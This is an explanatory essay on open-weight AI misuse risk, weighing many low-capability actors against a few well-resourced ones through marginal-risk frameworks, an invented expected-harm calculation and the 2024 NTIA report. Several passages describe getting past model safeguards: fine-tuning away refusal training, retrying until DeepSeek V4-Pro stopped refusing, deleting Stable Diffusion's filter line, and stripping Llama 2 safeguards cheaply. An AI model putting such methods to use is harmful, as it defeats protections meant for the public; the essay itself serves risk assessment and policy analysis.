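# Does the risk of open-weight AI come from many weak actors or a few strong ones?

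## The two answers and how to compare them

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight.

Open weights help researchers, small companies and organisations that must keep their data in-house, but they also help people who want to do harm. People who assess this danger disagree about where most of it comes from. One view is that it comes from low-capability actors, meaning the very many people and small groups without specialist training, money or organisation, who each gain a little. The other is that it comes from high-capability actors, meaning state services, organised criminal groups and expert teams, who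 are few but might gain something decisive. Actors with moderate technical skill fit neither view neatly.

AI companies have not settled the matter either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve leading developers as of April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon described "a non-subject matter expert". Google DeepMind described low- to medium-resourced actors for those weapons and well-resourced states for cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. Most of the companies with detailed descriptions build closed models, and Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing comparable.

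### What a release changes

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can log requests, screen them for dangerous content, ban users, fix a flaw for everyone at once and take the model offline. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). People can run copies unobserved on private machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

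Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The filters run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights do not get them. The effects of the training are in the weights, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, says that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

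It is less clear how far an ordinary person can use these freedoms. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's largest Llama model on one's own hardware in early 2025 required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Tse and colleagues argue that, at the frontier, this kind of misuse risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors because of the computing power and expertise such models demand. But they add that ordinary users can get around this obstacle by downloading a model that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards and republished.

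Cost does little to stop anyone willing to rent access to a hosted open-weight model. AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's list price, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5. Renters give up some secrecy, however, because the host can monitor and block them.

### The case for many weak actors

Dario Amodei makes the fullest argument for worrying about many weak actors in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models. The essay covers several dangers of powerful AI, and its section on people who misuse AI to cause destruction deals mainly with biology.

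Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. People who could release a plague have usually spent years learning how, and they rarely have the motive because they tend to have a promising career, a stable character and a lot to lose. Those with the motive tend to lack the skill and discipline. A model that could coach an average person through the work over weeks or months, answering questions and correcting mistakes, would give them the ability. Amodei suspects that there are many malicious but otherwise ordinary people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

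That section is about models that people rent. Anthropic screens its rented models with a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. The classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Nobody can make users of open-weight models run such a program, so the argument is stronger for those models.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that many unskilled attackers are disturbed people who may not have the patience for months of careful work. They may also fear infecting themselves, or want a form of violence that lets them choose their victims. Amodei accepts some of this and would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but calls it flimsy protection. He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists do put in time and effort, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize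 once". This reply is strong if a novice with a model can carry out the attack, but if not, the number of people with the motive makes little difference.

### The case for a few strong actors

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that instructions do not confer ability. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words but pass on by working side by side. Some of it belongs to a team as a whole and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. The staff who set up Soviet production of an anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed it. They still took five years, and they closed the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. A novice with a chatbot has no such help and cannot tell when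 the chatbot's instructions contain an error. An expert can judge the instructions better but must still check them in the laboratory.

This lowers the estimate for novices without showing that experts gain much, so the claim that strong actors gain something decisive needs other support. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an explainer written after the October 2023 US executive order on AI that open weights give a rival state or a hostile group a finished model without the expense of training one. Such actors may also have the laboratories, staff and time to turn advice into results. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, writing in *TIME*, complain that AI companies and others in the field have fixated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and examined states and terrorist groups too little. Richard Moulange, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report whom Robert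 Wiblin interviewed in 2026, agrees that the field has fixated on novices but thinks the main danger comes from the middle tier.

### The floor and the ceiling

The floor is the least skill an attack needs. The ceiling is the worst attack the best actors can carry out. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) used this distinction to separate two kinds of software. Language models such as GPT-4 would lower the floor, because they gather and explain existing knowledge and can help a beginner whose experiment has failed. Biological design tools, which are programs trained on biological data to help design new proteins or other biological agents, would raise the ceiling. Skilled groups might use them to make pathogens much worse than any in nature. States might also find biological weapons more attractive if they could predict and direct the effects. In the 1960s the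 United States developed biological weapons but never put them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops.

Sandbrink also considered the combined effect of language models and design tools. If language models let people without much training use design tools, the ceiling of harm rises and far more people can reach it. The distinction between many weak actors and a few strong ones then matters less, because the weak ones can carry out attacks that previously only the strong ones could. Sandbrink also expected that language models able to do research on their own might one day raise the ceiling themselves, so the separate roles of the two kinds of tool were a forecast for the near term.

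Experts were still drawing this distinction in June 2025, when more than 50 of them met in Washington. Some stressed "diffusion", the spread of ability to more people, and others stressed "amplification", the growth of what sophisticated actors can do, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Several cautioned that tacit knowledge and the variability of experiments make it hard to predict how quickly either will occur in practice.

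### Measuring what a release adds

The baseline is the situation without the release, including the closed models, search engines, textbooks and earlier open-weight models that an attacker could use anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. Uplift is how much more one actor can do with the model than with their next best option. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk and judged the existing research insufficient to establish it.

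A good deal of AI misuse doesn't involve open-weight models and so belongs to the baseline. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and Breaking Defense (2026) cites it as an example of lone attackers turning to AI. The case is evidence that low-capability actors ask AI for help, but because ChatGPT is a closed service, it doesn't show what open weights add.

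For the most capable open-weight models, the baseline includes closed systems that are somewhat ahead of them. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. A new open-weight release at that level therefore mostly makes existing ability available without the monitoring, filters and bans that apply to closed models.

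Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk every time while the total risk keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this.

The net risk of an open-weight release is the harm it adds minus the harm it helps prevent. Defenders can run open-weight models on their own systems to look for security flaws or respond to an attack. Tse and colleagues think the balance depends on whether such defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

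### A formula and an invented example

Expected harm is the average yearly harm. For one group of actors it is the product of four numbers, and the total is the sum over all groups:

expected yearly harm = sum over groups of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success)

A release can change any of these terms. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument concerns a novice's chance of success, while the objection about impatient attackers concerns attempts per actor, which can change even if the other terms don't. Sandbrink notes that al-Qaeda started to pursue anthrax seriously only after the US government had commented on the risks of bioterrorism. A model that merely makes an attack look easy could therefore lead more people to try. A release that raises the ceiling on harm increases the damage per success.

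Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 weak actors make 1,000 attempts a year in total, an average of 0.01 each, and that a release raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 3%. Suppose also that ten strong groups make one attempt each a year, and that the same release raises their chance from 0.5% to 1%.

| Group (invented numbers) | Attempts a year | Damage per success | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Added harm |
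|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 weak actors | 1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 strong groups | 10 | $1 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |

The strong groups account for 99% of the added harm, although the weak actors make a hundred times as many attempts. If the weak actors made only $50,000 attacks, they would have to make 100,000 attempts a year to add as much harm as the strong groups.

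Now suppose the model also gives each weak attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming the $1 billion attack. A thousand attempts would add a further $100 million a year (1,000 × 1/10,000 × $1 billion), which is twice what the strong groups add. The two groups break even when the chance is about 1 in 20,000. So the answer depends on whether weak actors can carry out high-damage attacks, even very rarely. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect odds that small, and estimates of this kind that use real data, for bioterrorism and for cyberattacks, rely heavily on expert judgement.

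Some kinds of abuse never cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Their total harm depends on the number of attempts and the harm to each victim, and weak actors can easily cause most of it.

### Why averages mislead

Harm of this kind has a heavy tail, meaning that a few events cause most of the total and the damage in almost every year is far from the average. With the 1 in 10,000 chance included, the weak actors in the example cause an average of $101.5 million of damage a year. They would cause around $1.5 million in about nine years out of ten, and at least $1 billion in the remaining year.

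A record of past incidents is therefore weak evidence about the risk. The ten strong groups together succeed about once in twenty years before the release and about once in ten years after it. The probability of a decade without a success is about 61% in the first case and 37% in the second, so such a decade would be little help in judging whether the release had doubled the danger.

Small errors in the inputs also matter more than usual. If the weak actors' chance of the large attack is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, that attack adds $10 million a year instead of $100 million, and the strong groups are again the larger problem. Few people could say with confidence which estimate is closer to the truth.

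Comparing averages also leaves out how severe the worst outcome could be. A certain loss of $50 million and a 5% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected harm. A government might reasonably fear the second more, since a society can absorb many moderate losses but may not recover from a very large one. Amodei's point about a motive that needs to appear only once is persuasive largely for this reason.

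### Actors with good alternatives

A group can be extremely dangerous and still gain little from open weights. Sandbrink observes that skilled, well-resourced actors either have access to restricted tools through legitimate work or have the ability and contacts to get around the restrictions. If the strong groups in the example could already reach a 0.9% chance of success by other means, such as a model of their own, the release would add 0.1 percentage points and raise expected damage by $10 million a year instead of $50 million.

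Anyone who attributes most of the marginal risk to strong actors has to explain what open weights give those actors that they could not get otherwise. One candidate is secrecy, because the developer has no log of how a private copy is used. Another is the freedom to fine-tune the model on their own data.

Without an open model, a weak actor's best option is often a closed model that refuses harmful requests and whose developer may notice them. An open model that lacks those safeguards could make a larger difference to such a person. The difference is smaller if closed models are easy to trick into answering, because the person then has less need of an open one.

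### What each answer implies for policy

If most of the harm comes from weak actors, barriers are worth building even if experts can get past them. Sandbrink argued that less sophisticated attackers are often opportunists who are unlikely to get round access controls, and recommended keeping the weights of powerful language models unpublished. Amodei favours classifiers on AI models and a law requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Such screening works regardless of which model the customer used. Hosting sites can also remove models whose safeguards have been stripped out.

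Access controls do much less against strong actors. Sandbrink suggested using intelligence and law enforcement against skilled groups outside government, because a serious weapons effort goes through repeated rounds of design and testing that leave traces. For states, Sandbrink suggested stronger norms against biological weapons, a way to verify compliance with the treaty that bans them, and better methods of tracing an attack to its source. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would also start with export controls and on-site inspections before regulating AI. Export controls make a covert programme buy from scattered suppliers whose equipment may be incompatible, and even the prospect of an inspection can lead a programme to halt work and move its materials.

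Concern about strong actors also changes what a developer should test. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could extract from it through fine-tuning, because its behaviour at release is a poor guide to that. They also recommend staged release. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such a schedule gives defenders some time, but once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control which kinds of actor can use them.

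## The 2024 academic framework for marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in February 2024, a week after the US government began a public consultation on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. They thought that imprecise claims were largely why people disagreed about the danger. Their cautionary example was a 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which Gopal and colleagues looked at what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight model about obtaining a pandemic virus. The MIT team concluded that policymakers had to prevent the spread of model weights, but it had not checked how much of the same information was already on the internet. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found that the group with the model did significantly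 better.

Kapoor and 24 colleagues came from 16 organisations, including Meta and EleutherAI, which publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Assessors take one kind of misuse at a time, such as scam emails, and go through six steps.

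1. Threat identification. Assessors describe the misuse and how someone would carry it out. They also name the possible malicious actors and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state-sponsored group would use different methods.
2. Existing risk without open-weight models. Scammers already send such emails, so assessors establish how much damage they do.
3. Existing defences without open-weight models. Email providers filter messages, operating systems warn users about malicious software, and the law punishes fraud.
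4. Evidence of marginal risk. Assessors compare the open-weight model with web search, closed models and other tools. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and neither does one that writes scam emails which the filters catch anyway. Assessors should not presume that closed models are safe, because users can get round their safeguards too.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk. People can improve the filters or build new defences, sometimes with the help of open-weight models.
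6. Uncertainty and assumptions. Assessors state what they have taken for granted, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Only the first step is directly about actors, but its answer affects the later steps, because a state intelligence service and a teenager have different alternatives to the model and different ways to get past a defence.

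Kapoor and colleagues did not present the framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it, and it covers only misuses that someone has already thought of. It therefore estimates marginal risk rather than net risk, although its fifth step accounts for some of the ways a release helps defenders.

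### How seven earlier studies scored

To test the existing research, the team chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and graded how fully it covered each step. Hazell (2023) wrote about spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), Musser (2023) about disinformation, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) about scams with cloned voices, and Lakatos (2023) about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) wrote about computer-generated sexual images of children. The MIT study covered biological weapons. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) discussed many dangers, but the team graded only its treatment of cyberattacks.

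| Study | Actors named | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell (phishing) | Low-skilled scammers | Full | Part | None | None | Part | None |
| Seger and colleagues (cyberattacks) | Nobody clearly | Part | None | Part | None | Part | None |
| Musser (disinformation) | Propagandists | Full | Part | None | None | Part | Full |
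| Gopal and colleagues (biological weapons) | Individuals without training | Full | None | Part | None | None | None |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone (voice cloning) | Malicious users with or without machine-learning expertise | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
| Lakatos (sexual images without consent) | People who need no machine-learning skill | Full | Part | None | Part | Part | None |
| Thiel and colleagues (sexual images of children) | Hobbyist groups and forums | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

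Six of the seven analyses were incomplete, so none of the six is enough on its own to show that open weights increase the risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that being incomplete does not make these analyses wrong.

Four studies had no evidence of marginal risk. Musser, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues replied that writing is probably a small part of the cost of an influence campaign, because propagandists must also maintain fake accounts and avoid moderators. Thiel and colleagues did better because they measured a baseline, finding that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and described how a surge of such images would burden moderators and the police.

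The studies scored highest on the first step, identifying the threat, where six got full marks. The standard was not very high, though. That step is supposed to establish the attackers' resources, but "propagandists" could mean one person with a laptop or a government agency with hundreds of staff.

Most of the seven studies were also about low-capability actors. Musser's examples included Chinese and Russian state operations, but no study in the table focused on what a state's hackers or weapons scientists would gain. The table is therefore mainly an assessment of research on many weak actors, and it hardly covers the case that the risk comes from a few strong ones.

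### The two worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues then applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse: using software to find security flaws in other software, known as automated vulnerability detection, and digitally altering pictures to make sexual images of people without their consent.

In the first example, the possible attackers were individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored organisations. Sophisticated attackers had long used automated tools. Some relied on fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to see what makes it fail, and the free toolkit Metasploit could also help. Defenders used the same kinds of tools, protected their systems in several layers and paid outsiders to report flaws.

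Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models pose a low marginal risk for finding software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with them. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open-weight models. Closed models were also a weaker safeguard than they seemed, because security engineers routinely look for flaws in code, and a developer that monitors requests cannot easily tell who means harm. In a demonstration, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the same dangerous memory error in a piece of real code.

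That judgement depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The developer of a closed model can help defenders keep better access by holding the model back from the public. Zhang mentions that Anthropic at first did this with its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. An open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day unless the developer gives defenders early access. The judgement was also about the models of early 2024. By 2026, AISI's testers were running open-weight models through long simulated attacks on whole networks.

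The actors in the imagery example were typically individuals, or groups who had met on services such as Reddit and Telegram, and they made images of people they knew and of public figures. This abuse also predated open-weight models. People had used Photoshop for it for years, and a Telegram bot built on simpler software had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Users could also get round the generator's safeguards.

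Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from abusive images made with open image generators, because several documented cases had already clearly harmed the victims. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the generators, many of which could run on a phone or a laptop. They were more hopeful about action against versions tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

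### Did the actors or the evidence make the difference?

One way to find out is to change the actors and see whether the verdicts change. If the cyber example had been only about unskilled individuals, the point about sophisticated attackers and their existing tools would have mattered little. An amateur can download Metasploit but may not know how to use it, so a model that explains each step could help a lot. But there would still have been no known case of an amateur using an open-weight model this way, so Kapoor and colleagues would probably have reached the same verdict with a weaker argument.

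The finding on imagery depends more on which actors are assessed. A state service that wants to blackmail an opponent with a fake picture can employ a skilled photo editor, and an open-weight model would save it some time and money. An assessment of such services alone could have found a low marginal risk. The finding of considerable risk depends on both the documented harm and the fact that the people causing it had previously lacked the skill to make such images.

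The cyber verdict therefore resulted from a lack of evidence, while the choice of actors mattered more for the imagery verdict. The cyber example would have been clearer with separate verdicts for individuals, small groups and states, because they have such different alternatives to the model that one verdict can hardly be right for all three.

The two kinds of misuse also differ in how easily evidence comes to light. Abusive images circulate, and victims often learn of them. A hacker who uses a private copy of a model to find a flaw leaves no sign of having used it, and a state has strong reasons to hide its use. A method that requires evidence of harm will therefore tend to confirm the risk from many careless people sooner than the risk from a few careful ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that open-weight releases can help well-resourced actors in particular, and warns that the absence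 of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, because the absence is still weak evidence of safety.

### Whom Seger and colleagues feared

Seger and colleagues published their paper a few months before the framework and reached a more restrictive conclusion. They accepted that openness had done far more good than harm in ordinary software, and that the AI models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some near-future models would, and argued that developers should not publish those models' weights, at least at first.

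They described different malicious actors for different dangers. Non-experts might gain access to known biological weapons, and criminals might use cloned voices and personalised emails for fraud. They considered authoritarian governments the most likely to use AI to watch and control their populations. For cyberattacks, they described targets such as electricity grids and weapons controls but did not specify the attackers, so Kapoor and colleagues gave them only partial credit for identifying the threat.

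They conceded that fairly few people had enough skill and computing power to misuse an open-weight model, but gave three reasons to expect that number to grow. First, more people were learning to work with AI models, and online guides were multiplying. Second, running a finished model cost far less than training one. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, whereas anyone could run it on rented processors for about $4 an hour. Third, technical progress was making fine-tuning cheaper. An attacker might not need to run the model for long, because a single critical flaw could be enough to disrupt important infrastructure.

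The greatest concern in this argument was moderately skilled actors, who fit neither the "many weak" nor the "few strong" side. Someone with the equivalent of a graduate course in machine learning could fine-tune a model, according to the argument, though experience would help. Removing some safeguards took less skill. For example, users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code.

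Seger and colleagues accounted for the baseline by using questions from Shevlane and Dafoe, who had examined in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe asked how likely each side would be to get the same knowledge without publication, how well each side can use it, how many people would work on solutions, whether good solutions exist and how easily they spread. With ordinary software, publication often helps defenders more, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway and a patch usually fixes a flaw completely. Problems in an AI model are harder to diagnose and repair, and nobody can make users of a downloaded copy install the repair. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that openness would help attackers more as models became more capable.

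The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because Kapoor and colleagues asked what the evidence of early 2024 showed, while Seger and colleagues asked what to do about models that did not exist yet and so could have no record of harm. They disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. A developer who waits for proof of harm may get it only after releasing a model that cannot be recalled, while a government that acts without proof may restrict many harmless models. CSET observed that people facing such uncertainty tend to fall back on whatever they already care about most, such as security or innovation.

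Kapoor and colleagues left some room for compromise. They wanted researchers to build realistic threat models, or to explain what we can learn in general from a speculative one. Experiments before a release can provide that kind of evidence without anyone having been harmed. Seger and colleagues likewise wanted developers to assess a model's risks before publishing it, including what someone could do with it after fine-tuning.

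### Small risks from many people

The framework's first step covers who the actors are and what resources they have, but it does not explicitly cover how many there are or how often they would try. The case for worrying about many weak actors depends on those two numbers, which are among the four in the formula for expected harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release adds $5 a year in expected harm per user. With 10 million users, that is $50 million a year, as much as the ten strong groups added in the earlier example. An assessor who pictures one typical user will see only the $5 and call the harm negligible.

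The framework from Kapoor and colleagues partly accounts for the number of actors. In its second step, assessors are supposed to establish the existing risk to society, which includes how many people are already involved. The team marked studies down for not doing so. Hazell gave examples of successful phishing but no broader account of the damage, and got only partial credit. Thiel and colleagues got full credit because they measured how common the abusive images were. But an assessment can still miss the number of new people a release would draw in, which might be the larger effect for bioterrorism or image abuse.

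Assessing each misuse separately creates a similar difficulty. A developer makes one decision that covers scams, cyberattacks, image abuse and everything else, so several risks could each look tolerable while their sum does not. Kapoor and colleagues had a good reason to separate misuses, because people who speak of "cybersecurity risk" often confuse finding flaws with writing malicious software, and the two need different defences. But to add up the results afterwards, an assessor would need estimates in a common unit, such as dollars or deaths, and the framework produces only ratings such as "low" and "considerable".

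Even a correct sum would leave out cases in which one actor helps another. Tse and colleagues divide users of an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They think the interaction between these tiers matters more than any single tier. For example, ordinary users may download a model that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards. The original framework can cover such interactions if the assessor thinks of them. In the imagery example, a few people with some skill tailored the models and many others used them.

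### A baseline that rises with each release

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem of risk that grows in small steps the "boiling frog" scenario. The name comes from the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because no single moment is alarming.

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of its current level. After the tenth release, the chance is about 2.6%.

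The 2025 report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of total risk before measuring what each release adds. If the limit in this example were 2%, the eighth release would cross it. Any limit on total risk will eventually stop a developer whose own release added an ordinary amount. The eighth developer might complain that this is unfair, since its release added hardly more risk than the seventh.

It is debatable how far this objection applies to the framework as Kapoor and colleagues wrote it. In their second and third steps, assessors describe the risk and the defences as they would be without any open-weight models. On that reading, the baseline excludes earlier open-weight releases, so they cannot make a new one look harmless. But the fourth step also allows a comparison with the status quo or other reference points, and a developer will naturally prefer the one that gives the smallest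 estimate of marginal risk. The comparison includes closed models in any case, so it becomes more lenient as they improve.

Excluding earlier open-weight models from the baseline also has a drawback. It blames a new model for the whole danger even when a widely downloaded older model already gives the same help, in which case withholding the new one prevents nothing. A developer deciding on one release should compare it with the world as it is, while a government deciding whether to allow open-weight releases in general should compare them with a world that has none. Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from applying the answer to one of these questions to the other.

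A fixed limit also has to be set by someone, and according to Tse and colleagues, nobody had formulated risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models as of November 2026. Kapoor and colleagues did not propose one, though they warned that low marginal risk in 2024 did not guarantee low marginal risk in the future.

### How later assessments have changed the framework

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency adopted the definition of marginal risk in a report later in 2024. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* used the concept as a way to keep restrictions proportionate to the risk, and the 2026 edition presents it as one possible approach to open-weight models.

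Two assessments from 2026 have revised particular steps of the framework. Zhang in effect expands the first step. An assessor would describe an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time, rather than by a label such as "expert" or "low-skilled". Among AI companies, the coding start-up Magic had come closest to this in a 2024 policy, which described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power.

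Zhang wants evaluators to fix this description before they begin, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance, because the details affect the result. A model that completes a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts may be useless to an attacker who can make only five attempts but valuable to one who can make a hundred. An evaluator who has not decided which attacker to imitate can report either result. Even with a precise description, assessors still need a baseline, and Zhang notes that they often find it difficult to agree on one.

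Tse and colleagues keep the baseline comparison alongside their worst-case tests, and propose using the comparison to decide how much testing a model gets. A release that surpasses the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but it brings back the problem of the rising baseline. A model that would have needed a full audit in one year could qualify for the simplified evaluation two years later only because closed models had improved, even though it could do just as much damage if used by someone without access to them. Tse and colleagues therefore also recommend periodically reviewing whether the growth in capabilities across releases has changed the threshold for publishing.

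## The 2024 NTIA report

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Among other tasks, it called for advice to the president on the risks and benefits of open weights, including a recommended policy. This job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It gave its advice that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

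NTIA recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for now, while watching for signs of danger and keeping the option to restrict them later. It thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models.

The emphasis on novices in NTIA's weapons analysis came from the White House's order, which was issued before anyone had sent NTIA a comment. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA generally put the cut-off at 10 billion. The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was powerful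 cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, with no attacker specified. The third was evading human control, which NTIA considered too speculative to discuss in any depth.

### What counted as a marginal risk

NTIA took its definition of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote their framework, also recommended the concept in a joint comment from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Most commenters who discussed it agreed. NTIA then set three conditions that a risk had to meet.

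1. Open weights make the risk larger than it is with closed models. A danger that arises equally from both does not count.
2. The risk is larger for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, which includes search engines and AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
3. The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond what existing open-weight models already make possible. NTIA's reason was that nobody can withdraw published weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet public.

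Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing open-weight models allows the baseline to rise with each release. NTIA partly recognized this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but it proposed no limit on total risk.

The conditions also make evidence hard to find. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and they can learn little from them about the next model. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability.

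NTIA proposed testing the best closed models as an early warning, since open-weight models tend to reach the same level later. It called the time in between the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about how long this runway was. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Meta said no general estimate was possible. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the runway.

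The gap seems to have become short, at least for hacking. In mid-2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months. NTIA's report came out nine months after the order that requested it, so a government working at that speed would finish its study after the open-weight model was public.

### Non-experts and weapons of mass destruction

NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. First, the models are accessible to people who could not build one themselves or trick a closed one into answering. Second, people can share altered copies, with instructions for misusing them, without the developer knowing. As an example of a cheap alteration, NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a mid-sized Llama 2 model for less than $200.

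But NTIA judged that no current model, open or closed, gave people any uplift on these tasks over what they could find on the internet. It based this largely on RAND's comparison of people with and without a language model. NTIA added that getting information might not be the hardest part of making a weapon, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The judgement about uplift covered only the models of 2024, and Anthropic's measurements suggested a substantial effect just a year later.

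Biological design tools were the more relevant software for experts. NTIA said that sufficiently capable ones deserved attention whatever their size, but most were below the 10-billion-parameter cut-off. Evo, a model trained on DNA, had 7 billion parameters.

Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The centre argued that when weights are public, other people can add a dangerous ability that the developer left out. It knew of no published evaluation of how much tools like Evo, or a language model trained on virology papers, would help someone design a biological weapon.

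The finding of no uplift applies only to general chatbots and the people in RAND's experiment. There was hardly any evidence either way about experts with specialised tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare export controls on open-weight models, but did not ask for them to be imposed immediately.

### Cyberattackers of varying skill

For cyberattacks, NTIA said the marginal risk was unclear and probably depended on the method of attack and on what the attacker could already do. It did not attribute the risk to one kind of attacker.

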